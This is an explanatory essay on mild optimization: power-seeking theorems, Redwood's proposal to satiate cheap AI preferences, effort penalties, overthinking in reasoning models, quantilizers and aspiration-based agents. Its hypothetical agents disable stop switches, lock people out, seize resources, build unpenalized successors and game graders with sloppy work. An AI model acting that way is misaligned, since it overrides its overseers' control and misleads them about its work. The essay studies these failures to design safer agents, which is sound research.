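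The theorem requires a finite list, the right symmetry between outcomes, and an agent that chooses among final outcomes and can bring about whichever it picks. An agent that chose its movements at random would be a different case. As Turner and Tadepalli put it, turning a steering wheel at random is not the same as driving to a random destination. They use another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, to argue that the tendency should appear only in capable systems. A learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whichever items its designers reward, so changing the reward can't redirect it to other rooms. A better explorer can be redirected, and under most rewards it would leave the first room.

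The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about what an agent will do by counting rearranged utility functions. He criticizes an earlier theorem about maximizers, by Turner and other colleagues, but thinks many of his points apply to the later versions. A particular agent acts on the utilities it has, not on rearrangements of them. To predict its behaviour from the theorem, one would have to show that training could easily have given it a rearranged version instead.

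Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. He replaces the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most utility functions favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, and counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

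The *Pac-Man* example has the same weakness. If deaths from the red, pink and blue ghosts counted separately, there would be three ways to die and two ways to live, and the tendency would be towards death.

Turner and Tadepalli show that a threshold alone doesn't make an agent indifferent to survival. But they say their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

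### Can an agent be reliably lazy?

In "It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness", from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that making an AI dislike hard work, instead of giving it a threshold, is unlikely to work if the AI is very intelligent. They imagine someone who hates doing more than necessary and gets the chance to create a hard-working servant who will do everything for them from then on. Even a person who doesn't mind work, but stops once the job is done, might find building the servant as easy as doing the job, which is Armstrong's argument in everyday terms.

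They also point out that a more intelligent and better-equipped agent gets more done with the same effort. If a lazy broom in the cauldron example refuses any plan that takes more than two units of effort, it can't lock people out while plan D takes 100. But if better tools made everything 100 times easier, plan D would take one unit and the broom could use it. A broom that always looked for the *least* effort would still choose plan A, which would now take a hundredth of a unit. The point about equipment is therefore a stronger objection to agents with a fixed limit on effort than to agents that minimize effort.

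Developers could try to train an AI to be lazy, using a large and expensive programme of practice problems that penalize it for doing too much or persisting too long. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would change the AI only superficially, and that the change would not last once the AI was capable enough to cure cancer and could reflect on and modify itself. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for a planner than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They add that companies wouldn't want a lazy AI because it would be less profitable.

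The page relies on analogies with lazy people, on predictions, and on a general appeal to lessons from past research, and it reports no experiment. Armstrong's reasoning supports the worry about servants, at least for an agent that ignores what the servant will do. The argument depends more on the claim about simple structures, which is hard to assess without evidence about how trained systems represent restraint.

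Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, takes a different approach in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). Training might give an AI some unintended preferences that would take very little to satisfy, such as wanting a high score from whatever program grades its work. Withholding the score gives the AI a reason to cheat, so Redwood proposes giving the AI what it wants as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously.

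To set the payment under this proposal, the developers take a typical task and offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most. If the AI gambles and loses, it gets a neutral outcome, such as an average reward. The developers adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent, repeat this for other kinds of task, and then pay S whenever the AI appears to cooperate.

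An AI with only cheap preferences should then try to take control only if it thinks its chance of success is above

0.99 × (its confidence that the developers will keep paying)

If the agent is 90 per cent confident in its developers, it needs an 89 per cent chance of success. If it is only 50 per cent confident, a chance just under 50 per cent is enough, so the developers' honesty matters a great deal.

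This AI can still be a maximizer. The payment leaves it little to gain and a lot to lose from a drastic plan, so it stops working once such a plan is more reliable than the developers' promise. An AI that could seize control as reliably as plan D fills a cauldron, 9,999 times in 10,000, would have no reason to settle for 0.99. Redwood accepts this and says that satiation can't keep an AI safe once it is vastly more powerful than humanity.

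It lists other drawbacks too. The AI may not reveal what it wants, perhaps because it expects disapproval, or it may overestimate its chance of taking control. It may also have ambitious aims. Redwood's example is an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easily satisfied and 10 per cent ambitious and hostile. Once the developers have satisfied the easily satisfied motives, the ambitious ones drive nearly all its behaviour, although it would still care about losing what the developers give it. Satiation could also hide problems, since developers might dismiss strange behaviour as a harmless preference and would see fewer real examples of misconduct to learn from.

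The hoped-for benefit is greatest for an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores, and so does sloppy work that looks good to the grader. Redwood compares it to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls the food but is less reliable when the trainer can't see it or when it has found a spilled bag of kibble. Research on AI safety is often hard to check, so an AI doing it is usually like the dog the trainer can't see. If the AI already had its score, it might concentrate on the research.

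Redwood's evidence is also thin. The post relies mainly on the comparison with hunger and on a hypothetical story about an AI called Alex. Its only trial was two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. In each, the model was asked to explain the importance of the Stamp Act to the American Revolution and to choose between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The first prompt contained a mistake that made the donation at least as good as the gamble in every case. The model chose the donation in that conversation, refused to choose in the second, and generally denied having such preferences. The trial tested whether the model would say what it wanted, with no clear result, but not whether a satisfied AI behaves better.

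The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a restrained disposition could last in a superintelligence, while Redwood wants to change a weaker AI's incentives without changing its disposition. They come closest on the question of effort. Redwood thinks a satisfied AI might stop trying sooner, for example after its code has failed the same tests ten times. Some people who commented on drafts saw no reason the AI would become less useful, while others thought the loss of usefulness was almost certain to make the proposal fail. Developers could measure the loss before deployment and try to train it away. But Redwood warns that training an AI to work hard despite being satisfied might teach it to care more about succeeding at the task, and the payments might then no longer satisfy it.

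## Charging the agent for effort, and language models that re-check easy sums

A fixed limit on effort makes everything below the limit free. Designers could instead charge the agent for every unit of time, energy or computation it uses. With such an effort price, the agent chooses the plan π with the highest value of

P(success | π) − λ × effort(π)

where λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of effort, expressed as a probability of success. If λ is 0.001, the agent will spend up to ten more units to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. It is still a maximizer, but it adds a safeguard only if the gain in probability is greater than λ times the extra effort, so it stops where the next safeguard would add less than it costs.

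The five plans for the cauldron, from filling it once (A) to seizing the town's water (E), then score as follows.

| Plan | Probability of success | Effort | Score if λ = 0.001 | Score if λ = 0.0001 | Prices at which the broom chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.9699 | 0.025 to 0.97 |
| B | 0.995 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.9948 | 0.0005 to 0.025 |
| C | 0.999 | 10 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.00001 to 0.0005 |
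| D | 0.9999 | 100 | 0.8999 | 0.9899 | about 0.000000009 to 0.00001 |
| E | 0.99999 | 10,000 | −9.00001 | −0.00001 | below about 0.000000009 |

Above 0.97 the broom leaves the cauldron empty, because filling it costs more than success is worth.

The broom chooses plan B, in which it looks in the cauldron and tops it up, over a fifty-fold range of effort penalties, so the designers don't need to set the penalty exactly. They do need to set it in proportion to the value of success, which affects the broom's choice here but wouldn't if the broom counted only success. If success were worth 1,000 and the penalty stayed at 0.001, the broom would choose plan D and lock people out.

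A threshold sets how reliable the plan must be, however much effort that takes, while a penalty on effort sets how much effort the agent will make for a given gain in reliability. Suppose the cauldron leaks so badly that plan B works only 60 per cent of the time, while plan C's sensor and guard still bring the chance of success to 99.9 per cent. At a penalty rate of 0.001, the broom will now use the sensor and guard, because they add 0.399 to the chance of success and only 0.008 to the penalty.

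### When searching for a plan costs effort

Looking for a better plan takes effort too. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post, illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets, each printed with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many as she likes and then cash in the highest. If the tickets are free, she should never stop. If each costs c and her best so far is x, another ticket improves her best by (1 − x)²/2 on average, so she should stop as soon as x reaches

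1 − √(2c)

If each ticket costs 0.02, she stops once she gets at least 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. If each costs 0.005, she keeps buying until she gets at least 0.9, which takes ten on average. If each costs 0.5 or more, she has no reason to buy any.

She maximizes her winnings throughout, but she behaves like Simon's flat hunter, who takes the first flat that is good enough. The price of searching determines her threshold, so nobody has to choose it for her.

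Penalizing an agent for computation may also change how it responds to its off switch. Once the penalty for further checking outweighs the benefit, the agent does best to compute as little as possible, and the post suggests that it might switch itself off. Russell's coffee robot would then have a reason to shut down after delivering the coffee, which goes further than LeCun's claim that it would have no reason to resist. But the same penalty can make an agent give up at the start if the task looks too hard.

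### Cheap safeguards that do harm

The effort penalty keeps the broom from carrying out plan D only because locking people out and disabling the stop switch takes 90 units of effort. Suppose the workshop has electric locks, and the whole operation takes one unit. It still raises the probability of success by 0.0009, so the broom will do it at any penalty below 0.0009 per unit. With a penalty of 0.0001, the broom used to stop at plan C, but now it goes on to plan D.

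At a charge of 0.0007 per unit of effort, the broom does without the sensor and the guard, which are harmless but add only 0.0005 per unit to its chance of success. It still locks the doors, which is harmful, because that adds more for the same effort.

The designers could raise the penalty for each unit of effort to 0.001. But if locking the doors took only a hundredth of a unit, they would need a penalty above 0.09 to prevent it, and the broom would then no longer check whether the cauldron was full. If locking the doors took less than about 0.0009 of a unit, any penalty high enough to prevent it would also stop the broom from filling the cauldron at all.

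Effort is a poor measure of harm. For a program, deleting a company's records may take no more work than copying them. Penalizing effort can also make an agent more careless. If a cat is asleep on the path to the well and walking round it takes an extra tenth of a unit of effort, a broom scored only on success has no preference between treading on the cat and going round, while a broom also penalized for effort prefers to tread on it.

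### What the price leaves out

The formula's measure of effort adds up several things, such as hours, electricity and water, which the designers have to list. In plan E, seizing the town's water takes 9,900 more units of effort than plan D. If 9,850 of those units are water, and the designers forgot to list water because Mickey has a free well, the formula counts only 50 extra units. The broom will then seize the town's supply at any price below 0.0000018, about 200 times the old limit.

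An effort penalty can easily miss the burden on other people in the same way. If the broom can get the neighbours to carry the water, it saves its own effort and isn't penalized for theirs.

An agent can also escape the effort penalty by building, or turning itself into, a maximizer that has no such penalty. Armstrong's inequality showed only that a satisficer would accept such a change. A broom penalized for effort would prefer the change to plan B if it were easy and reliable and the penalty covered only the effort of making it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* therefore proposes that the optimizing done by any machine an agent creates should count against the agent. This is hard to define because, as *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out, the agent should be penalized for the thinking it delegates, but not for all the thinking people will ever do afterwards.

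The post gives an argument for using an effort penalty even if it is flawed. An agent penalized for searching will tend to take the first plan that is good enough, so it may never reach the one that evades the penalty. This helps only for a while, because even a small chance of finding the loophole adds up over many decisions. Once the agent has found it, searching incurs little penalty and the agent looks harder for further loopholes, so a mild agent could become extreme quite suddenly.

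In an online discussion about a machine that controls street lamps, an engineer suggested scoring the machine by F − G, where F depends on the light reaching several detectors and G is a penalty that rises with resource use. F is constant across a broad range of acceptable brightness and counts for only five years, after which the owners will review the system. G rises at an increasing rate, perhaps very steeply once resource use is far above what the job should need. The machine might still analyse the risk of an asteroid strike, but because the analysis also uses resources, it would stop once it predicted that no defence would add more to F than to G.

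Penalizing the square of the broom's effort makes λ easier to choose, because the broom then picks plan B over a two-hundred-fold range of λ instead of a fifty-fold range. But it also gives an agent a reason to split up the work. One machine using 10,000 units of effort would incur a penalty of 100 million times λ, while 100 machines using 100 units each would incur a total of one million times λ if each machine's effort were measured separately.

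Another participant objected that the lighting machine might make money on the stock market and buy a generator to reduce the cost of its thinking to nothing, or build a copy of itself without the meter. The engineer replied that G should cover everything directed towards the goal, including money the machine had earned, and that an AI able to make such plans would already understand what that meant. As with the coffee robot, this understanding limits the machine's behaviour only if its score depends on that understanding rather than on a meter reading.

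### Thirteen answers to 2 + 3

Language models provide the closest measured parallel to an agent that isn't penalized for effort. They write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens, before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) explains, standard training gives a correct answer the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000, which amounts to setting λ to zero in the formula above.

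Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, giving 13 solutions. It counted objects, subtracted to check the addition, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic, where the answer might have been different.

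They then tested that model and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school sums to school competitions, and used another language model to divide each response into separate solutions. The models averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 solutions per problem. When a response contained the correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92 per cent of the time. On the easiest set, QwQ's first solution took up only 38.7 per cent of the tokens in the response.

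Some of those later tokens served a purpose, because Chen and colleagues had the correct answers and the model did not. A better test is how often a check finds a mistake. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the reasoning steps of four later models. In the model it describes in most detail, 40 to 58 per cent of the steps that reflected on the model's own work were rechecks of earlier results, and about 85 to 95 per cent of those rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

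The remaining 5 to 15 per cent of rechecks corrected something, a far higher rate than the paperclip factory's recount, which had one chance in 10,000 of finding an error. Some of this checking must be worth the effort. Long and colleagues recorded which kinds of recheck had been useful in the past and discouraged the others while the model was working. This saved up to 20.3 per cent of tokens without reducing accuracy.

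### What the extra reasoning buys

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod, and on hard ones. Most reasoning models used more than 1,300 tokens of reasoning on a simple question, though OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 154. Some models can run with reasoning on or off, so comparing their results in the two modes gives a rough estimate of what each token adds.

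| Model | Simple questions: gain in accuracy | Gain per 1,000 tokens | Hard questions: gain in accuracy | Gain per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2 points | 1.4 | 33.7 points | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.4 points | 0.9 | 36.6 points | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.9 points | 2.7 | 26.2 points | 2.2 |

An owner who required at least two percentage points of accuracy for every 1,000 tokens would switch reasoning off for simple questions and on for hard ones with either Qwen model, and leave it on for both with Sonnet 4. Whether a model overthinks therefore depends on how much accuracy the owner requires per token, and a small gain on an easy question can be worthwhile if it takes few tokens. However, these figures are averages over all the reasoning, and the last few hundred tokens probably add much less than the first.

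Two groups have measured this more directly by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,880 correct responses from four models. Depending on the model and the problem set, an average of 61 to 93 per cent of the steps came after the model could first give the correct answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half the responses. This suggests the models could have answered many of these problems with hardly any working, although the method also counts lucky guesses as finished work. When a different model had to answer from the same partial working, these averages fell to between 31 and 60 per cent.

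Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled 16 answers at every stopping point to reduce the effect of chance. Across six open models, 64.3 per cent of reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak. By the end, accuracy had fallen 9.03 percentage points below that peak, so some of the extra reasoning did harm. Treating the highest of many noisy measurements as the peak exaggerates the fall, but probably doesn't explain all of it on a set of hard science questions, where accuracy fell 17 points. All six models are fairly small and were released in 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

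### Does the reward favour endless checking?

Zhai and colleagues write the training objective as the probability of a correct answer minus λ times the expected number of steps, where λ is again the charge for effort. They claim to prove that if λ is zero, no policy that stops in a finite expected time is optimal. Overthinking would then follow from the reward alone, whatever the model or training method.

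The theorem seems to be wrong as they state it. In their model, a problem needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. A reasoner that can tell when it has made K successful steps can stop there, sure of being right. This takes K/p attempts on average, which is six if K is 3 and p is one half.

The conclusion does hold for a reasoner that can't tell whether it has finished. Suppose a single success is enough, p is one half, and the reasoner never learns whether an attempt worked. After t attempts, its chance of being right is 1 − (½)ᵗ, which is always below 1, so another attempt always helps. The broom is in the same position when the cauldron seems full but it can't be certain. If each attempt took 0.01 off the reward, the reasoner would stop after six, when its chance of being right is 98.4 per cent. When the reward ignores length, an unsure reasoner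 therefore has a reason to keep checking, and even a sure one has no reason to stop.

Training may simply have left the models with a habit of checking, because responses that included checks were correct more often. The evidence doesn't imply that they plan to maximize a probability, and several findings fit a habit better. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the easier competition problems and 3.0 on the harder ones, even though mistakes are more likely on the harder ones. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the second solution often repeated the method of the first. A planner that wanted more certainty would do better to use an independent method, as the 2 + 3 response did with subtraction.

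*APR* (2026) reports that models also go on at length after settling on a wrong answer. Sometimes they reach the token limit before giving a final answer, and fail a problem they might have solved. A competent maximizer would not fail for that reason. Some of the models also learned to reason by imitating other models' output, and may have copied the checking from it.

### Length penalties and token budgets

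The usual way to charge a model for length is to change its reward during training. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a correct answer earns

1 − γ × length

and a wrong answer earns 0, with γ (gamma) kept small so that correctness still matters most. Unlike the effort price, this charges nothing for the length of a wrong answer.

The difference matters on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1, each token of reasoning reduces the reward by 0.00002, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and no chance without it. If the penalty applies to every response, the expected reward for reasoning is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the model learns to give up at once. If it applies only to correct responses, the expected reward is 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and the model keeps trying. This may partly explain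 why applying the penalty only to correct answers makes training more stable, which *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* treats as not yet fully explained. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes other precautions, such as adjusting the penalty to the model's current accuracy or training the model to meet a token budget stated in the user's request.

A simpler method gives no reward to any response over a fixed length. In *DLER*, an NVIDIA project, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that earlier attempts at this had lost accuracy mainly because of the learning algorithm. At the start of training, all 16 of the model's responses to nearly half the problems scored zero, mostly because they were too long, so the model learned nothing from those problems. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) instead made a small model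 less likely to write particular words associated with overthinking. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer shorter versions of its own correct responses.

| Method | Tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: keep the first correct solution and one check | 45% on competition problems (MATH500) | 93.0% to 92.8% |
| The same, on a harder competition (AIME 2024) | 46% | 46.7% to 43.3% |
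| Keep only the first correct solution | 58% on MATH500 | 93.0% to 91.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: fixed limit on length | Over 70% | No loss |
| The same, with a small training set | 55% | Lower on some tasks |
| The same, then merged with the original model | 47% | No loss |
| *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*: discourage certain words | 9% (23% in a compressed model) | Up about 2 points |

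The loss on AIME 2024 is a single problem out of 30, so it may be chance. On MATH500, which is more informative, keeping one check used about 315 more tokens per problem and gained 1.8 percentage points. That is a much larger gain per token than the reasoning models in the earlier table got on simple questions. With a moderate penalty for effort, the first check would still be worthwhile but most of the later ones would not, just as plan B is still worthwhile.

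Under a fixed limit, by contrast, the model that Liu and colleagues trained first shortened its responses sharply, then gradually lengthened them until they reached the limit, because tokens below it carried no penalty. They saved a further 11 to 15 per cent by tightening the limit on problems the model could already solve reliably.

Making a model reason less on easy problems can worsen its results on hard ones. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters could reason 90 per cent less on primary-school problems and still answer correctly. It also warns that too high a penalty can leave a long correct answer with almost no reward. Aggarwal and colleagues found that methods of reducing overthinking often worsened results on hard problems. Those problems may need more persistence, since *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that models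 working on them often abandon a promising approach too early.

A model that decided when to stop as it worked could in principle avoid much of this loss. Guan and colleagues calculated the best possible results for three strategies: deciding beforehand whether to reason at all, setting a token limit for each question, and stopping partway through. Stopping partway did best for a given number of tokens. But they used the correct answers to find the best stopping points. The published methods they tested didn't have those answers, and all did worse.

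## Choosing among ordinary plans, or aiming at a set success rate

A penalty on effort restrains the broom only when harmful plans take more effort than harmless ones. Designers could instead compare the broom's plans with what people ordinarily do, since hardly anyone asked to fill a cauldron disables the stop switch, even when that would be easy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into an exact rule. An agent that follows the rule is called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

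A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, such as the chance that a person doing the job would choose it. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and draws one plan at random from that fraction. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximizer that considers only plans a person might choose.

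Suppose people would choose the five cauldron plans with the base probabilities below. Like the plans' other figures, these are invented. With q at 0.1, the broom starts with the plan most likely to succeed and works down until it has collected a tenth of the total probability. Plans E, D and C together account for 0.05, so it takes the other 0.05 from plan B and nothing from plan A. Multiplying these shares by ten makes them add up to 1.

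| Plan | Chance of success | Base probability | Share in the best tenth | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: seize the town's water | 0.99999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| D: lock people out, disable the stop switch | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| C: add a sensor and a guard | 0.999 | 0.0489 | 0.0489 | 0.489 |
| B: look and top up | 0.995 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| A: fill once | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

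The broom fails 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for people. But it chooses one of the two harmful plans 1.1 per cent of the time, ten times as often as people do. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable plans chooses one far more often, 40 per cent of the time. Listing 96 ways of seizing the water as separate plans would not make the broom more likely to choose a harmful one, because the 96 entries would have to split the same base probability of 0.01 per cent.

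### Why harm grows by at most 1/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof of the property that makes this work. If γ(a) is the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

because the quantilizer either drops a plan, keeps part of it or keeps all of it, and then divides by q. Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

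Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. Nobody has to know h. Even if the designers forget to mention floods, fires or harm to the neighbours, the limit still holds, and it stays low as long as people's ordinary plans rarely cause such harm.

Taylor also proved that if designers know nothing about the true costs except that the base distribution keeps them low on average, no other method achieves more than quantilizing for the same guarantee. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of her work. Arbital describes the situation as a contest with an adversary who can make unusual outcomes as bad as he likes. He could easily target an agent that aimed at a single unusual outcome, so the quantilizer spreads its choice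 over many.

The cauldron is a worst case because the harmful plans are also the ones most likely to succeed. As q shrinks, the harm therefore equals the limit until the broom chooses only harmful plans.

| q | Chance of success | Chance of plan D or E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9777 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.9854 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1 | 0.9970 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.9991 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 1 |

A designer who looked only at the middle column would see steady improvement all the way down. *Embedded Agency* warns of such a setting, which seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In principle, the designers can set q by dividing the harm they expect from the base distribution by the harm they are willing to accept, but they would need to know both amounts.

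### Whose plans are ordinary?

The quantilizer's behavior now depends on the base distribution. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. For example, a system told to reduce cancer rates could do so by giving people some other terminal illness first. If the base distribution assigns that plan a very low probability, the quantilizer will rarely choose it, even though the plan gets the maximum score under its utility function.

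The rarity of the bizarre plans is hard to measure. If one person in 10,000 would seize the town's water, 1,000 recorded jobs have a 90 per cent chance of including no case of it. In that case, a broom that chose only from the recorded plans would never seize the water either. But a model trained on the recordings has to estimate the probability of plans that aren't in them. If it gave plan D a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, a broom using that model would lock people out one time in ten.

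People's plans may also be harmless only because people are too weak to carry them out. Someone who tries to seize a town's water will usually fail, but a capable machine that copies the attempt may succeed. The formula therefore has to use the harm the plan would do if the machine carried it out.

A base distribution that gives every plan the same probability offers no protection against extreme plans. If each of the five plans has a probability of 0.2 and q is 0.1, the broom always chooses plan E. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about keeping options open covers quantilizers, but the version they analyse draws from a uniform distribution over outcomes, which is very different from imitating people.

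Carey found that the guarantee also depends on a less obvious condition, a limit on how much overlooked good a plan can do. Suppose half of people's ordinary plans do good worth 100 that the utility function overlooks, and the other half do overlooked harm of 100. On average the base distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 will choose only from that half. Such a limit is a reasonable assumption for a broom filling a cauldron, because ordinary ways of doing that seldom have very good side effects, but it probably isn't for an agent that runs a company.

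Carey also tested quantilizers on three video games and simulations in which the stated goal differed from the real one. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right, so a maximizer parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In another, a hopping robot that was rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score indefinitely. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recordings of human play, and in all three they did better at the real goal than the maximizers did.

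The quantilizers clearly outperformed plain imitation of all the recordings only in the hopping robot task, and only when q was 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this is true only of the maximizer baselines. One likely reason the quantilizers didn't do better is a shortage of data. The pinball game had 380 recordings, so the best hundredth is about four games, too few for a network to learn much from.

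The commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler way to build something similar: draw N plans from the base distribution and carry out the best one. The agent can choose only from the plans drawn, so its chance of choosing any given plan is at most N times that plan's base probability, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q at 1/N. With N at 10, the broom chooses plan D or E 1.09 per cent of the time and succeeds with probability 0.996. A language model trained only to predict human text could supply the draws. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer by itself is harder, and a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, calls it an open problem.

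### Many jobs and many steps

If the broom fills a cauldron every day, then over 100 jobs it has a 67 per cent chance of carrying out plan D or E at least once, compared with 10 per cent for people. The guarantee still holds, because the expected number of harmful jobs is only ten times as high (1.1 instead of 0.11), but the town may still find the risk too high.

The problem gets worse when the jobs are steps in a larger scheme. Suppose a drastic plan requires three unusual steps, such as copying a key, learning when the waterworks is empty and buying a very long pipe. If people take each step independently one time in 100, they take all three one time in a million. A broom that quantilized over complete plans with q at 0.1 would take all three at most once in 100,000 times. If it quantilized separately at each step, it could take all three once in 1,000 times, because the factor of 10 would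 apply at each step and multiply to 1,000. To keep the overall factor to 10 in a ten-step job, the broom would need a q of about 0.79 at every step, which is close to plain imitation.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, extends them to long sequences of decisions by assuming that the unknown harm is a penalty in the reward. If each step has its own penalty, the harms add up instead of multiplying. But the key, the timetable and the pipe are each harmless on their own, so penalties for single steps would not capture a scheme like this one unless the model of the environment included a record of what the broom had already done.

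Quantilizers are also poor at tasks that people rarely manage. The inequality for harm applies to success as well, so a quantilizer's chance of success can't be more than 1/q times the base distribution's. If people succeed at something once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will succeed at most once in 100. To have an even chance, it needs q to be 0.002 or less, and the limit on harm is then at least 500 times the human level. Quantilizers therefore suit the cauldron and coffee tasks, which people already do well, but a designer who wanted a cure for cancer would have to give up most of the protection against harm.

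### Would a quantilizer stay one?

A satisficer's criterion doesn't rule out replacing itself with a maximizer, and a quantilizer might do the same. Arbital considers the quantilizer progress because, unlike a satisficer, it is not indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximizer. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

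These statements are compatible. If people would give the job to a maximizer once in 10,000 times, the broom will do so at most once in 1,000. That makes delegation rare, but the method doesn't rule it out, and doing it once is enough to end the restraint for good. The protection also depends on delegation being unusual. Programmers routinely write software that maximizes something, so a quantilizer that imitated them might do it often.

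### A target instead of a ranking

A quantilizer still ranks its plans and prefers those near the top. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, drops the idea that more is better. Its agents receive an aspiration, which is a target value or range for some quantity. For example, a system that managed the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output, instead of maximizing a function of temperature and income.

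In the simplest version, which *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* sets out, the agent makes the expected value of one quantity equal to a target. Suppose the broom should fill the cauldron with probability 0.99. None of the five plans has exactly that chance, but the broom can choose at random between two of them. Plan A one time in five and plan B the other four gives

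0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.995 = 0.99

The agent now gains nothing from a higher chance of success. But choosing plan A a third of the time and plan E two-thirds of the time also gives a 0.99 chance of success, and the target alone is no reason to prefer the first mixture.

An exact target can also make an agent fail on purpose. The broom could carry out plan B most of the time and instead leave the cauldron empty about one time in 200. An aspiration range of 0.99 to 0.996 avoids the need for this, because plan B satisfies it on its own.

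### Passing the target on

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) work out how an agent can keep to its aspiration over many steps. They assume that the agent knows the probability of every result of every action, that there are finitely many situations, and that the agent never returns to a situation it has left.

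When the target concerns a single quantity, the agent calculates before it starts the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each situation and after each action. In each situation, it then picks a candidate action using any criterion the designers like. If that action would make the expected total too low, the agent also picks one that would make it too high, and vice versa. It chooses between the two at random, giving the first action as high a probability as the target allows. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target for the rest of the job.

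The new target keeps the same relative position within the range that is still possible. Suppose that after the first bucket there is a 0.9 chance that the cauldron proves sound, in which case the broom can still achieve anything from 0.991 to 0.999, and a 0.1 chance that it leaks, in which case the range is 0.891 to 0.999. Before the broom knows which, the average range is 0.981 to 0.999, and the target of 0.99 is exactly halfway up. So the broom aims for the halfway point of whichever range it ends up with. That is 0.995 for a sound cauldron and 0.945 for a leaking one, and

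0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.945 = 0.99

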